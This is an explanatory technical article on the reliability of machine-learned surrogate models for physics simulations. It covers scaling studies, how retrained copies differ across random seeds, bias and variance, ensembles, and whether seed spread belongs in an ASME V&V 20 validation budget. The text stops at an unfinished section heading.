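Jakeman and colleagues consider convergence tests feasible today for a few kinds of learned model backed by theory: polynomial chaos expansions, Gaussian processes and certain operator-learning methods. A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the uncertain inputs, and a Gaussian process interpolates between training examples using an assumed degree of smoothness. For a polynomial fit, the optimization error is zero apart from rounding, which removes one obstacle to a regular convergence curve. If the observed rate is slower than the theoretical rate, the engineer can look for a bug or an unexpected kink in the function.

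For other networks, they recommend running convergence tests and reporting the results anyway. The most immediate use of these tests is deciding what to spend money on. If the error is still falling at close to $N^{-1/2}$, more simulator runs should help. If it has levelled off, a different network or better training is more promising.

They also suggest a test on artificial data, which uses a network with random weights to generate training examples and then trains a second network of the same architecture on them. The second network can represent the answer exactly, so the approximation error is zero. If the error still levels off as the data grow, the cause must lie in the training or the program.

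The Darcy example suggests how to make an ordinary scaling study more reliable:

1. Decide in advance how the size of the network, the length of training and the grid will change as the data grow.
2. Use at least four amounts of data and train several networks from different seeds at each. In the experiments of Yen and colleagues, the initial weights often accounted for more of the variation in error than the choice of training set.
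3. Fit the curve without the largest size, then check how well it predicts that size.
4. Report the whole range of floors that fit the data about equally well.

Even a study that passes this check measures only average performance on inputs like those in the test set. When de Hoop and colleagues tried inputs about twice as large as those in training, the errors were generally higher and fell more slowly as they added data. Huang and Stuart found a moderate average error on the car problem but much larger errors for some designs. The worst was a relatively tall car with strong pressure variations over the hood, and a smooth scaling curve would not have revealed its large error.

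## How much do retrained copies of a model differ, and what does that spread measure?

The spread among networks that differ only in their random seed measures the part of the error that changes from run to run. Averaging several copies removes most of that part. The spread does not measure errors that every copy makes, such as those inherited from the training data.

Many papers report no spread. *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet* (Mandl, Ricken and colleagues, 2025) used one seed per test problem and described this as standard practice in the field, because it saves computing time. On the two-dimensional Allen–Cahn equation, its method had a 42% smaller error than a network that predicts the whole time span at once. The improvement may well be real, but a single run of each method is weak evidence for it, because on one of the problems below the worst of ten seeds had twice the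 error of the best.

### What changes from one run to the next

Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, list two things that the seed of an ordinary feedforward network can control besides the initial weights and the order of the training examples: which examples are set aside to decide when training should stop, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. To isolate one source of randomness, a modeller has to give it its own seed and hold the others fixed.

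| Source of variation | Does the seed control it? | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes | Change only the weights; keep the data and their order |
| Order of examples, dropout | Yes | Save one set of initial weights and start every run from it |
| Points where a PINN checks its equation | Usually | Keep the initial weights and draw new points |
| Choice of training examples | Only if the program draws them | Draw new training sets; keep the initial weights and the test set |
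| Search for good training settings | Only if it is part of the run | Repeat the whole search |
| Hardware and software | No | Fix every seed and repeat the run, then change the machine |

Hardware can affect the result of training through rounding. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and the order in which it adds the partial sums can vary. In single precision, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 when computed from left to right. If the processor combines the last two numbers first, the answer is 0, because 99,999,999 rounds to 100,000,000. Thousands of training steps can amplify such differences.

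Raste and colleagues avoided this problem by using only ordinary processors and fixed software versions. To check this, they trained 50 times with every seed fixed and got identical results.

The next experiment used networks trained on four tables of data, including one of Californian house prices. On the house prices, the gap between the best and worst of 50 runs was 8% of the median error when only the training seed varied, and about 25% when only the random data split varied.

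The second figure overstates the effect of the training data, because each split also changed the test set. For every algorithm tested on another dataset, of bicycle rentals, the same three splits gave the lowest errors and one other split gave the highest. The algorithms included neural networks and decision trees, which learn in very different ways, so a likely explanation is that some test sets were easier.

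Variation from separate sources does not add up. When Raste and colleagues removed dropout and reshuffling, leaving only the initial weights random, the gap on the house prices rose from 8% to about 19%. They tuned the two versions separately, which could also have affected the gap, but the comparison shows that some random elements can make training more consistent.

### Measured spreads

In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions*, Mousavi, Mishra and De Lorenzis (2026) trained neural operators to predict the fields inside a two-dimensional body from the conditions on its edge. For four problems, they trained ten copies from different seeds on the same 8,192 examples and scored each copy by its median relative error over 256 test cases.

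| Problem | Lowest error | Mean error | Highest error | Seed spread | Spread divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, values prescribed on the edge | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.04 | 17% |
| Poisson, mixed edge conditions | 0.84% | 0.94% | 1.01% | 0.04 | 4% |
| Elastic steel | 8.64% | 9.10% | 9.38% | 0.18 | 2% |
| Rubber | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 0.31 | 2% |

The copies differ most, relative to their error, on the easiest problem. On the hardest one, every copy has an error close to 13%.

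A spread like this helps us judge whether a change to a network made any difference. On the steel problem, the difference between two single runs of the same design has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \times 0.18$, or about 0.25 points. Mousavi and colleagues trained each variant of their design once. Simplifying the network's attention mechanism raised the error from 9.07% to 14.9%, far more than chance would explain. Increasing the number of learned fields that carry the edge conditions inwards raised it only to 9.22%. They count this as a slight deterioration, but a change of seed alone could easily have produced it.

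*A Neural Network Approach to Learning Solutions of a Class of Elliptic Variational Inequalities* (Alphonse, Hintermüller and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs with 50 different seeds on each of several obstacle problems, such as finding the shape of an elastic sheet stretched over an object. One network represents the solution, and a second is trained to find its errors. The seed affects the initial weights and the points sampled at each training step. In three quarters of the runs, the error was below 0.025 on the one-dimensional problems and below 0.065 on the two-dimensional ones. These are absolute errors, so they can't be compared with the percentages above, and they don't limit how large the error could be in the worst quarter of the runs.

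Alphonse and colleagues varied the seed as a substitute for running the program on many different devices. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the experiment does not test whether changing the device affects the result as much as changing the seed does.

They also used 50 seeds to choose how heavily to penalize a solution that dips below the obstacle. Of two candidate penalties, 900 produced the most accurate single run, but 500 had the lower average error across the seeds once they counted errors in the gradient.

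The largest reported difference comes from *Tuning Machine Learning Outcomes for Airfoil Aerodynamics Seed Sensitivity in Predictive Performance*, by Sterpu, Măriuța and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a network that predicts the lift and drag of 91 wing profiles, each under 200 flow conditions, and report that performance differed by up to 250% between seeds. Their abstract does not give the performance measure or the baseline for this figure.

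The 250% figure is probably a ratio of errors. It cannot refer to $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, because every copy had an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 1. The best copy's average error in lift was 1.1%. If the worst copy's error was 250% larger, it was about 3.9%, and if it was 2.5 times as large, it was about 2.8%. In either case, the copies' errors would differ by only a few percentage points.

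The gap between the best and worst runs also tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed results, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten runs and 4.5 with fifty. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow in this way, so it is the better figure to report.

### Noise from a finite test set

Test scores would vary somewhat even if all the copies were equally good. Suppose two image classifiers are both right 90% of the time on an unlimited supply of images, but make partly different mistakes. On 8% of images exactly one of them is right, and each is the correct one half the time. A test set of 10,000 images contains about 800 such images, so the difference in the classifiers' numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{800}$, or about 28 images. This corresponds to a seed spread of 0.2 percentage points, although neither classifier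 is better. With a million test images, the spread would be 0.02 points.

Jordan (2023) argued that much of the run-to-run variation in test accuracy is noise from the particular choice of test examples. If so, picking the seed with the best test score mostly picks a network that did well on that test set by chance.

The same thing can happen with surrogates, since their scores also come from a limited number of test cases. A modeller can check by splitting the test set in half. If the copies that do better on one half also do better on the other, at least some of the difference is real. In Yen and colleagues' experiments on neural operators, some sets of initial weights tended to give higher or lower errors regardless of the training set. Chance in the test set alone would not easily produce this pattern, so Jordan's conclusion may not apply to these networks.

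### Separating the initial weights from the training data

Yen and colleagues drew 50 training sets for the polynomial problem from the previous section and saved 15 sets of initial weights for each of four architectures. They trained every set of weights on every training set, which gave 750 networks per architecture for each number and arrangement of output points. For a second problem, a steady Allen–Cahn equation on a square, they combined 10 training sets of 500 examples with 10 sets of initial weights. Both problems have exact answers, so the comparison contains no simulator error.

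Training every combination makes it possible to divide up the variation. Suppose that two sets of initial weights and two training sets gave these errors:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Initial weights B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Mean | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

For each factor, the method adds up the squared distances of its means $\mu_j$ from the overall mean $\mu$, and multiplies by the number $n$ of runs behind each mean:

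$$SS = n\sum_j (\mu_j - \mu)^2.$$

The squared distances of all four errors from 2.6% add up to 0.72. The initial weights account for $2\,(0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.64$ of this, or 89%, and the training sets for $2\,(0.1^2+0.1^2) = 0.04$, or about 6%. The rest comes from the two factors in combination, because changing the training set changes the error for A but not for B.

On the polynomial problem with evenly spaced output points, the initial weights usually explained most of the variation, and the choice of training set explained little. One exception was a DeepONet that builds its output from learned polynomials. It matched the training points closely, and the initial weights mainly affected its output between them. With 150 points, the test grid was the same as the training grid, so the initial weights had little effect.

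On the Allen–Cahn problem, the initial weights explained more than 80% of the variation for the Fourier neural operator (FNO) on every evenly spaced grid. For the ordinary DeepONet, more than 60% of the variation came from neither the weights nor the data alone. Each combination of weights and data had only one run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of particular pairings from other randomness during training.

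These are shares of the variation, so they give little information about its size. On the polynomial problem, the FNO's total variation fell as the number of points increased, but the initial weights explained a growing share of it. Aliasing added variation when there were few points. Once that effect faded, the small differences that remained came mostly from the initial weights.

Placing the output points at random, with different points for each function, increased the training set's share of the variation, because each new training set also brought new points. With few points, random placement lowered the total variation for two of the architectures.

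The effect of the training set may not stay small for problems whose examples take more computation to produce. Six coefficients determine each input polynomial, and four random numbers determine each Allen–Cahn example, so 250 or 500 examples cover the possibilities fairly well. Yen and colleagues suggest that their training sets were large enough to make the choice of examples unimportant for overall performance. A surrogate trained on 17 simulator runs, like the one Dovelos built, could depend much more on which runs were used.

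### Shared bias and variance

The spreads in Mousavi and colleagues' table are spreads of scores, and networks with the same score can make different predictions. If one network's answer is 13% too high and another's is 13% too low, both have an error of 13%, so their scores have no spread even though their predictions differ by 26% of the true value. To learn anything about the error in a particular answer, a modeller has to compare the predictions themselves.

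Let $y$ be the exact value of some quantity, let $f$ be the prediction of a network with a random seed, and let $m$ be the average prediction over all possible seeds. Then

$$f - y = (f - m) + (m - y).$$

Squaring this and averaging over seeds removes the cross term, because $f - m$ averages to zero and $m-y$ is the same for every seed. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f-y)^2 = \underbrace{(m-y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(f-m)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

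The seed spread is the square root of the variance. The bias is the error that the copies have in common.

Suppose the bias is 4% and the spread is 1%. The typical error of one network is then $\sqrt{4^2+1^2}$, or 4.1%. If the bias were zero, the typical error would be 1%, but the networks would agree with one another just as closely. Retraining can therefore show that the typical error is at least about 1%, but it sets no upper limit.

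All four parts of a surrogate's error can contribute to the bias. If an architecture cannot represent the solution closely, every copy shares the resulting error. Yen and colleagues found that ordinary DeepONets tended to produce solutions that were too smooth, and their average error on the polynomial problem was still 12% with the finest grid. Copies trained on the same examples also share errors caused by any gaps in those examples.

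The simulator's discretization error goes entirely into the bias. In a mesh convergence study, Mousavi and colleagues found that the training solutions for their Poisson problems were within 1% of those on a much finer mesh. The first row of their results shows an average network error of 0.24%, measured against solutions of the same kind as the training solutions, and a spread of 0.04 points. The mesh error could be larger than both. For the steel problem, the mesh error was about 3.3% in the strain and stress, and retraining the network on the same data a hundred times would not reveal it.

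The optimization error can also be mostly bias. In the two-weight model $u = a\sin x + b\sin 10x$, gradient descent is slow to correct $a$. Suppose the right value of $a$ is 1, and starting values vary across seeds around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a step size of 0.0001, 10,000 steps reduce every copy's error in $a$ to 37% of its starting value. The copies then average $a = 0.63$, with a spread of 0.037. Their shared error is 0.37, ten times the spread. Further training shrinks both at the same rate, so the spread still understates the error by a factor of ten.

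A real network can behave less regularly, because different seeds may lead to different minima. But every copy still has to cross the same kind of flat region, and if training stops early on all of them, they may all be wrong in the same way. Retraining from new seeds with the same method may not expose this error, but continuing the training with a stronger method can.

### What averaging removes

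Averaging the predictions of $M$ independently seeded copies divides the variance by $M$ and leaves the bias unchanged:

$$\text{mean squared error of the average} = (m-y)^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{M}.$$

How much this helps depends on which part is larger. In the table below, a single network has the same typical error in both cases.

| Networks averaged | Bias 4%, spread 1% | Bias 1%, spread 4% |
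|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12% | 4.12% |
| 5 | 4.02% | 2.05% |
| 20 | 4.01% | 1.34% |
| No limit | 4.00% | 1.00% |

An engineer can use this relation to estimate the bias on test cases with known answers. If averaging 20 copies barely reduces the error, most of the error is bias, and reducing it requires better data, a different network or better training.

Sterpu and colleagues also tried averaging copies on their wing profiles. Their best ensemble, of three copies, had an average error of 1.43% in lift and 1.19% in drag, compared with 1.1% and 0.57% for the best single copy. The ensemble's $R^2$ was slightly higher for both quantities. The two measures can disagree because percentage errors give more weight to cases where the true value is small. The comparison is also hard on the ensemble, because nobody knows before testing which of the ten copies will be best. Sterpu and colleagues recommend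 ensembles mainly because their results are more consistent.

Averaging the copies' predictions can also remove features that every copy has. If each network places a shock wave at a slightly different position, the average has several small jumps instead of one large one. Averaging lowers the mean squared error, but the result may satisfy the equation less well than any single copy does.

### Ensembles trained on a single data set

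Most ensembles vary the seed but use a single training set. Yen and colleagues tested whether 15 such copies could predict the performance of all 750 networks, which were trained on 50 data sets. From each group of 15, they estimated the error that 80% of networks would stay below and compared it with the figure for all 750.

This worked well for estimating the average error over many test functions. With 75 or more output points, most estimates were within 10% of the correct value. With 10 points, ensembles of FNOs and of kernel neural operators, which use learned integrals, tended to overestimate the average error.

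For individual test functions, the estimates were much less reliable. The next table gives results for 125 evenly spaced points.

| Architecture | Functions with an estimate off by more than 10% | Off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% | 16% |
| DeepONet with learned polynomials | 65% | 15% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |
| FNO | 11% | 0.3% |

Different training sets can have the same overall quality but leave a network weak on different functions. These weaknesses largely cancel when averaged over functions, so one training set gives about the same average result as another. They do not cancel for a single function, where 15 copies trained on the same examples share the same weakness. In the formula above, the effect of the training set is part of the bias as long as the set stays fixed, and it appears as variation only when copies are trained on newly drawn sets.

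The estimates were generally better on the Allen–Cahn problem, especially on coarse grids. For very accurate networks, a 10% mistake in the estimated error may not matter. But Yen and colleagues calculated all these errors from an exact answer, whereas an engineer with a new input has only the predictions, and their spread does not measure the error they share.

### How many seeds are enough?

A spread calculated from a few seeds is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the sample standard deviation of $n$ of them, then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives the following 95% intervals for $\sigma$, as multiples of $s$.

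| Number of seeds | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

With five seeds, a measured spread of 1% is therefore compatible with a true spread anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%. For the ten copies trained on the rubber problem, the measured spread was 0.31 points, and the true spread could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.57. Three seeds, a common choice when training is expensive, give little more than the order of magnitude of the spread.

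Ten seeds are usually enough to tell whether a large improvement is real, and about 50 are enough to estimate the spread to within roughly 25% of its true value. Running more seeds does not help with the bias. If the bias is 4% and the spread is 1%, going from five seeds to 50 only makes the estimate of the 1% more precise.

The intervals are also valid only if no run fails completely, and some do. One of the FNOs that Yen and colleagues trained on the Allen–Cahn problem did not converge, and some of the PINNs trained by Rathore and colleagues settled on a trivial solution with an error near 100%. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 77% chance that five seeds will include no failure. If ten runs all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 26%, and if fifty succeed, it is about 6%.

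Yen and colleagues left the failed network out of their results and excluded every run that shared its initial weights from that part of the variance analysis. This keeps one bad run from dominating the comparison, but the remaining spread describes only successful training. An engineer who does the same should report the number of failures next to the spread, since the next network trained could also fail.

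## Can the spread across training seeds serve as the numerical uncertainty in a validation budget?

The spread across training seeds belongs in a validation budget, but only as one part of the numerical uncertainty. Networks retrained with different seeds can share an error, which the spread does not include. If an engineer enters the spread as the whole numerical uncertainty, they may mistake that shared error for an error in the physics model.

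### The validation budget

The budget comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. In *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, Coleman traces the method to a US Navy research programme, run from 1996 to 2000, on whether flow simulations were reliable enough to help design ships.

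An engineer simulates an experiment and subtracts the measured value $D$ from the simulated value $S$. The difference is the comparison error $E$, which has four possible sources:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D.$$

The model error $\delta_{\text{model}}$ comes from wrong or simplified physics. The input error comes from inexact values for quantities such as the air's viscosity, the numerical error from solving the equations approximately, and $\delta_D$ from the measurement. The engineer knows $E$ but none of the four errors, and so estimates how large the last three are likely to be. Each estimate $u$ is a standard uncertainty, meaning the estimated standard deviation of that error. Together they give the validation uncertainty:

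$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}.$$

Adding squares assumes the errors are independent and so partly cancel. V&V 20 has a longer formula for when the simulation and the measurement share a source of error.

The model error then probably lies between $E - 2u_{\text{val}}$ and $E + 2u_{\text{val}}$. If the errors are normally distributed, the factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence. When $E$ is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model error is probably close to $E$. When $E$ is smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and we cannot learn much more about it from the comparison.

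Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that this is not a pass-or-fail test. A model error of 4% may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. The result also applies only to one quantity at one validation point, under the conditions of the actual experiment.

For a conventional simulation, $u_{\text{num}}$ usually comes from a grid convergence index (GCI). A modeller with a trained network can instead retrain it with different seeds, and the spread in the results has the right units for $u_{\text{num}}$.

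### How seed spread can change the conclusion

Suppose that a network predicts a drag 4% above the measured value. The experimental uncertainty is 1.5%, the input uncertainty is 1%, and retrained copies have a spread of 0.5%. With the spread as $u_{\text{num}}$,

$$2u_{\text{val}} = 2\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2 + 1.5^2} = 3.7\%.$$

The model error then lies between 0.3% and 7.7%. Zero is outside this range, so the engineer concludes that the physical model overpredicts drag. But if the copies share an error and the true numerical uncertainty is 3%, the range includes zero and the comparison does not detect a model error.

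| Numerical uncertainty | Twice the validation uncertainty | Range for the model error | Model error detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 3.6% | 0.4% to 7.6% | Yes |
| 0.5% (seed spread) | 3.7% | 0.3% to 7.7% | Yes |
| 0.87% | 4.0% | 0 to 8.0% | Borderline |
| 3% | 7.0% | −3.0% to 11.0% | No |

Because the formula squares each term, a spread of 0.5% has almost the same effect as no numerical uncertainty. The conclusion changes once $u_{\text{num}}$ passes 0.87%. If the 0.5% came from only ten seeds, the true spread could be about 0.9%, before counting any error the seeds share.

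A false detection matters because engineers respond to a model error by changing the physics. In V&V 20's worked example of a finned-tube heat exchanger, a second comparison uses a model that adds heat conductance at the contact between fin and tube. That is sensible when the model error is real. But suppose the 4% discrepancy consists of a model error of 1% and a network error of 3%. An engineer who adjusts the physics until the discrepancy disappears has changed the model error from 1% to −3%, which cancels the network error. The discrepancy will return when someone retrains the network properly.

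Good agreement can also be misleading. If $E$ were 1%, the budget would put the model error at no more than 4.7% with the seed spread, but at no more than 8% with a numerical uncertainty of 3%.

### The NACA 0012 study

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi worked through such a budget for a real experiment in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, which they presented at an ASME symposium in May 2024. The US Department of Energy's repository lists the paper as *Robust Assessment of Surrogate Model Credibility*.

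The NACA 0012 is a symmetrical wing section, and NASA maintains a validation case for it with wind-tunnel data from a 1988 report. Kirsch and colleagues simulated the flow in two dimensions with a common turbulence model, at angles of attack from −10° to 10°. They used Reynolds numbers (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow) of 2 million, 6 million and 8.95 million. Their grid study used grids of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells.

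A network then learned to predict the lift and drag coefficients from the angle and the Reynolds number. It had layers of 28, 128 and 256 neurons, and trained for 5,000 passes through 90% of the simulation data.

Each run of the network predicted lift and drag at only five random angles, so Kirsch and colleagues made 100 runs, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle. They used the average as the surrogate's prediction and the difference between the largest value and the average as its uncertainty. The five angles were probably the examples left out of training in that run. If so, both the training data and the initial weights changed from run to run, and the difference reflects more than the seed.

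This uncertainty did not replace the grid study. Kirsch and colleagues kept the simulation's GCI as the numerical term and added the surrogate's term beside it:

$$U_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{\text{surr}}^2}.$$

The capital letters denote uncertainties at 95% confidence, so the range for the model error is $E \pm U_{\text{val}}$, without a further factor of 2.

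| Term | How they estimated it | Lift coefficient | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation's grid error | GCI with a safety factor of 1.25 or 3 | Generally below 0.01 | Generally below 0.001 |
| Experiment | Difference between two measurements near 0° | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Surrogate | Largest prediction minus the average | Below 10% of the average, except near zero lift | Below 10% of the average, with one slight exception |
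| Inputs | Left out for lack of time and resources | None | None |

The surrogate's term was probably much smaller than 10% at most angles. Cross-validation, which tests a network on simulations left out of its training, gave a typical error of 0.00057 for lift and 0.00022 for drag, including the variation between runs. The largest of five normally distributed values lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so the surrogate's term should typically be at most about 0.0007 for lift and 0.00025 for drag. This is far below the experimental uncertainty for lift and about equal to it for drag.

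The difference between the surrogate and the experiment was below 20% over most of the range, except mainly at lift values near zero, where a small error becomes a large percentage. The difference was generally larger than the validation uncertainty, so Kirsch and colleagues concluded that the model had a real error. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's, which indicates that most of it came from the simulation. Predictions at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where the team had run no simulations and interpolated the GCI, were about as accurate as the rest.

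They call the error substantial but arguably manageable, and suggest correcting the surrogate for its consistent bias. They also note that the uncertainty bands contained only some of the measurements. A real model error would explain this, but so would bands that are too narrow. The bands left out input uncertainty, which would have widened them.

The experimental term has the same weakness as a seed spread, because two measurements in the same tunnel can agree closely and share an error. In an example from the slides for the talk *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024), experimenters glued grit to the wing to make the flow turbulent. Wrapping the grit around the leading edge lowered the best lift-to-drag ratio by 20% to 30% compared with a strip further back. Repeating a measurement with only one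 arrangement would not reveal this difference.

According to the slides, run-to-run variability was used to estimate the surrogate's numerical uncertainty. In the paper, however, the evidence that the surrogate was accurate comes from comparing it with the simulations, and the 100 runs showed only that it was consistent.

### Arguments for using the spread

A modeller can measure the spread across training seeds for the exact quantity and input of interest without knowing the right answer. A test-set error is an average over other inputs, and few equations have a usable certified bound on the error.

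Measuring the spread across seeds can also take little computing. The slides give training times of less than 20 seconds, so 100 runs would take about half an hour, while a single extra simulation on the finest grid involves 3.84 million cells. But for a large neural operator, ten retrainings may take more computing than the modeller has.

Another team can repeat the procedure and should get a similar spread. This is an advantage over an expert's guess, which is often the alternative when nobody has measured a term in the budget.

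Leaving the seed spread out of the budget would also be worse, because that means assuming that retraining makes no difference. Jakeman and colleagues recommend seed tests as part of verifying a learned model. But they list numerical, sampling and optimization errors as separate uncertainties, and consider quantifying only one of them typically insufficient.

### Arguments against it

The main objection is that the spread measures distance from the average copy, while $u_{\text{num}}$ should describe distance from the exact solution.

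A polynomial fitted by solving a linear system has no random seed, so refitting it to the same data always gives the same answer. Its seed spread is zero even if the polynomial is a terrible approximation. A modeller could also get zero spread from a neural network by fixing its seed. An estimate of numerical uncertainty should not fall to zero just because training no longer involves randomness.

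The same problem can distort decisions about training. For example, starting every run from the same pretrained weights would probably make the trained models more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If the spread counts as the numerical uncertainty, this change would look like an improvement in accuracy.

A further objection is that engineers usually deploy one network, not an ensemble. This is less serious, because the group's standard deviation describes how far a network picked at random is likely to be from the average. It does not describe in the same way a network picked for having the best test score, which is not a random draw, or an average of several networks, which varies less than a single one.

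The surrogate prediction in the NACA study is the average of about five runs. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% uncertainty of this average is about 0.9 standard deviations, so a term of about 1.2 standard deviations covers the variation between runs. The same term would be too small for a single network, whose 95% uncertainty is about 2 standard deviations.

A GCI can also miss the true error, as it did for Dovelos's faulty solvers, but it still estimates the distance to the solution that the program approaches on finer grids. The spread across seeds can't provide such an estimate, because retraining a network with the same size, data and method gives no trend to extrapolate to a limit.

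### Could a safety factor compensate?

Engineers multiply the estimated grid error by 1.25 or 3, and the same factors could be applied to the seed spread. In the worked budget, a factor of 1.25 gives a numerical uncertainty of 0.6% and leaves the false detection in place. A factor of 3 gives 1.5%, which raises $2u_{\text{val}}$ to 4.7% and removes the false detection, but reaching the true uncertainty of 3% would take a factor of 6.

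The safety factors in the GCI work because they multiply an estimate of the error itself, and because engineers can use the observed order of convergence to tell when they need the larger factor. Kirsch and colleagues, for instance, used a factor of 3 whenever the observed order differed from the theoretical order by 10% or more. The spread across seeds provides no similar way to tell when a larger factor is needed.

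A factor for seed spread would have to come from many problems with known answers. In the experiments of Mousavi and colleagues, the average error was about 6 times the spread in test scores on the easiest problem and about 50 times on the steel problem. These ratios use the spread of scores rather than predictions, so they don't give the factor directly, but their wide range suggests that a factor from one problem might not carry over to another.

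### Better entries for the budget

A modeller with a surrogate can usually avoid the problem at the validation point by running the original simulation under the conditions of the experiment. The difference between the network and the simulation is then an error of known size and sign. Coleman assumes that engineers correct for any such error before they estimate the uncertainties.

Suppose the network's drag in the worked budget exceeds the simulation's by 2.8% of the measured value. Correcting for this difference reduces $E$ from 4% to 1.2%. If a grid study estimates the simulation's numerical uncertainty at 1%, the model error lies between −2.9% and 5.3%, and there is no false detection. However, this validates only the simulation. The network still needs an error estimate at inputs nobody has simulated, which is where people want to use it.

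Held-out simulations can supply one. If the typical difference between the network and held-out simulations is 2.8%, and the grid uncertainty is again 1%, the combined numerical uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{2.8^2 + 1^2} = 3.0\%.$$

Adding the seed spread to the held-out error would count the variation between runs twice. The held-out error also includes errors that all copies share, except those inherited from the simulator, which the grid term covers. But it is an average over the test inputs, and it can be badly wrong outside the range of the training data.

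In a later study, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2025) tried to predict how the error varies between validation points. They simulated a much wider range of conditions for the same wing section and fitted a regression to the surrogate's validation error. They tested the estimated error and uncertainty on points kept out of the training data, and compared the surrogate's performance near the edges of that data with that further inside. This addresses the weakness of a single average, though a regression can also fail where it has no data.

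A certified bound is stronger where one exists. It limits the distance from the exact solution of the equations, so it can replace both the grid term and the surrogate's term. But it is not a standard deviation, and the error may sit at the limit every time, so the cautious choice is to add the bound $b$ in full:

$$E \pm \left(b + 2\sqrt{u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}\right).$$

In the worked budget, the square-root part comes to 3.6%. A bound of 0.3% would still let the engineer detect a model error when $E$ is 4%, but a bound of 1% would not. Dovelos's best certificates were far tighter than this, but many other certified bounds are so loose that they would be much larger than every other term.

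### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but its March 2026 list of verification and validation standards includes none published by that subcommittee (ASME, 2026). The list still includes V&V 20, now called VVUQ 20.

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025) reports that the subcommittee, chaired by Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has shifted its priorities to a general framework for judging whether a learned model is credible. The proposed framework covers models that predict physical values and starts from axioms that must hold for a credible model. An assessor checks whether each axiom can reasonably be shown to be true. Kaizer's summary does not mention seed studies or a term for numerical uncertainty in a validation budget.

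The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for a seed study. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets objectives for companies seeking approval for a learned model, and several of these objectives concern training.

| Objective | What the company should provide | Role of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | Suggested methods include k-fold sampling and bootstrapping, which vary the data |
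| LM-08 | Evidence that the model's bias and variance meet its requirements | None needed, because both come from the errors on the training data |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm | Random initialization is one of the sources that "may also be considered" |
| LM-12 | Evidence that the trained model is stable when its inputs vary | None, because this concerns effects such as sensor noise |

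LM-11 is the only one of these that refers to the initial weights, and its wording makes a seed study optional. Its guidance first mentions changes in the training data, such as replaced examples or labelling errors. It gives no number of runs, no limit on the spread, and no instruction for companies to convert the spread into an uncertainty.

EASA also uses "variance" in an unusual sense in LM-08, defining it as the variance of the model's error on its training data. A company can compute this from one network, so a model could meet the objective even if retraining it gave quite different predictions.

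Under two further objectives for surrogates, the company should record the accuracy of the simulation that the surrogate imitates (SU-01) and identify, document and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds (SU-02). EASA also expects the company to make the surrogate as accurate as the credibility of the original model demands, or to compensate for the shortfall. This resembles the budget of Kirsch and colleagues, which has separate terms for the simulation and the surrogate, but EASA does not specify how to estimate the surrogate term.

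The concept paper is guidance, and binding requirements may use different wording. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and other techniques. In November 2025 it also opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

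## Do models with equal test accuracy behave alike on other data?

Often they do not. Two networks trained with the same program and data can score equally well on held-out examples and still give quite different answers on inputs unlike those in the test set. A held-out error in a validation budget therefore covers only inputs similar to the test examples.

The differences vary widely in size. Retraining barely changes the average scores of some models. But in one speech-recognition experiment, six copies of a model had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on ordinary test recordings and up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection.

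### Many equally good models

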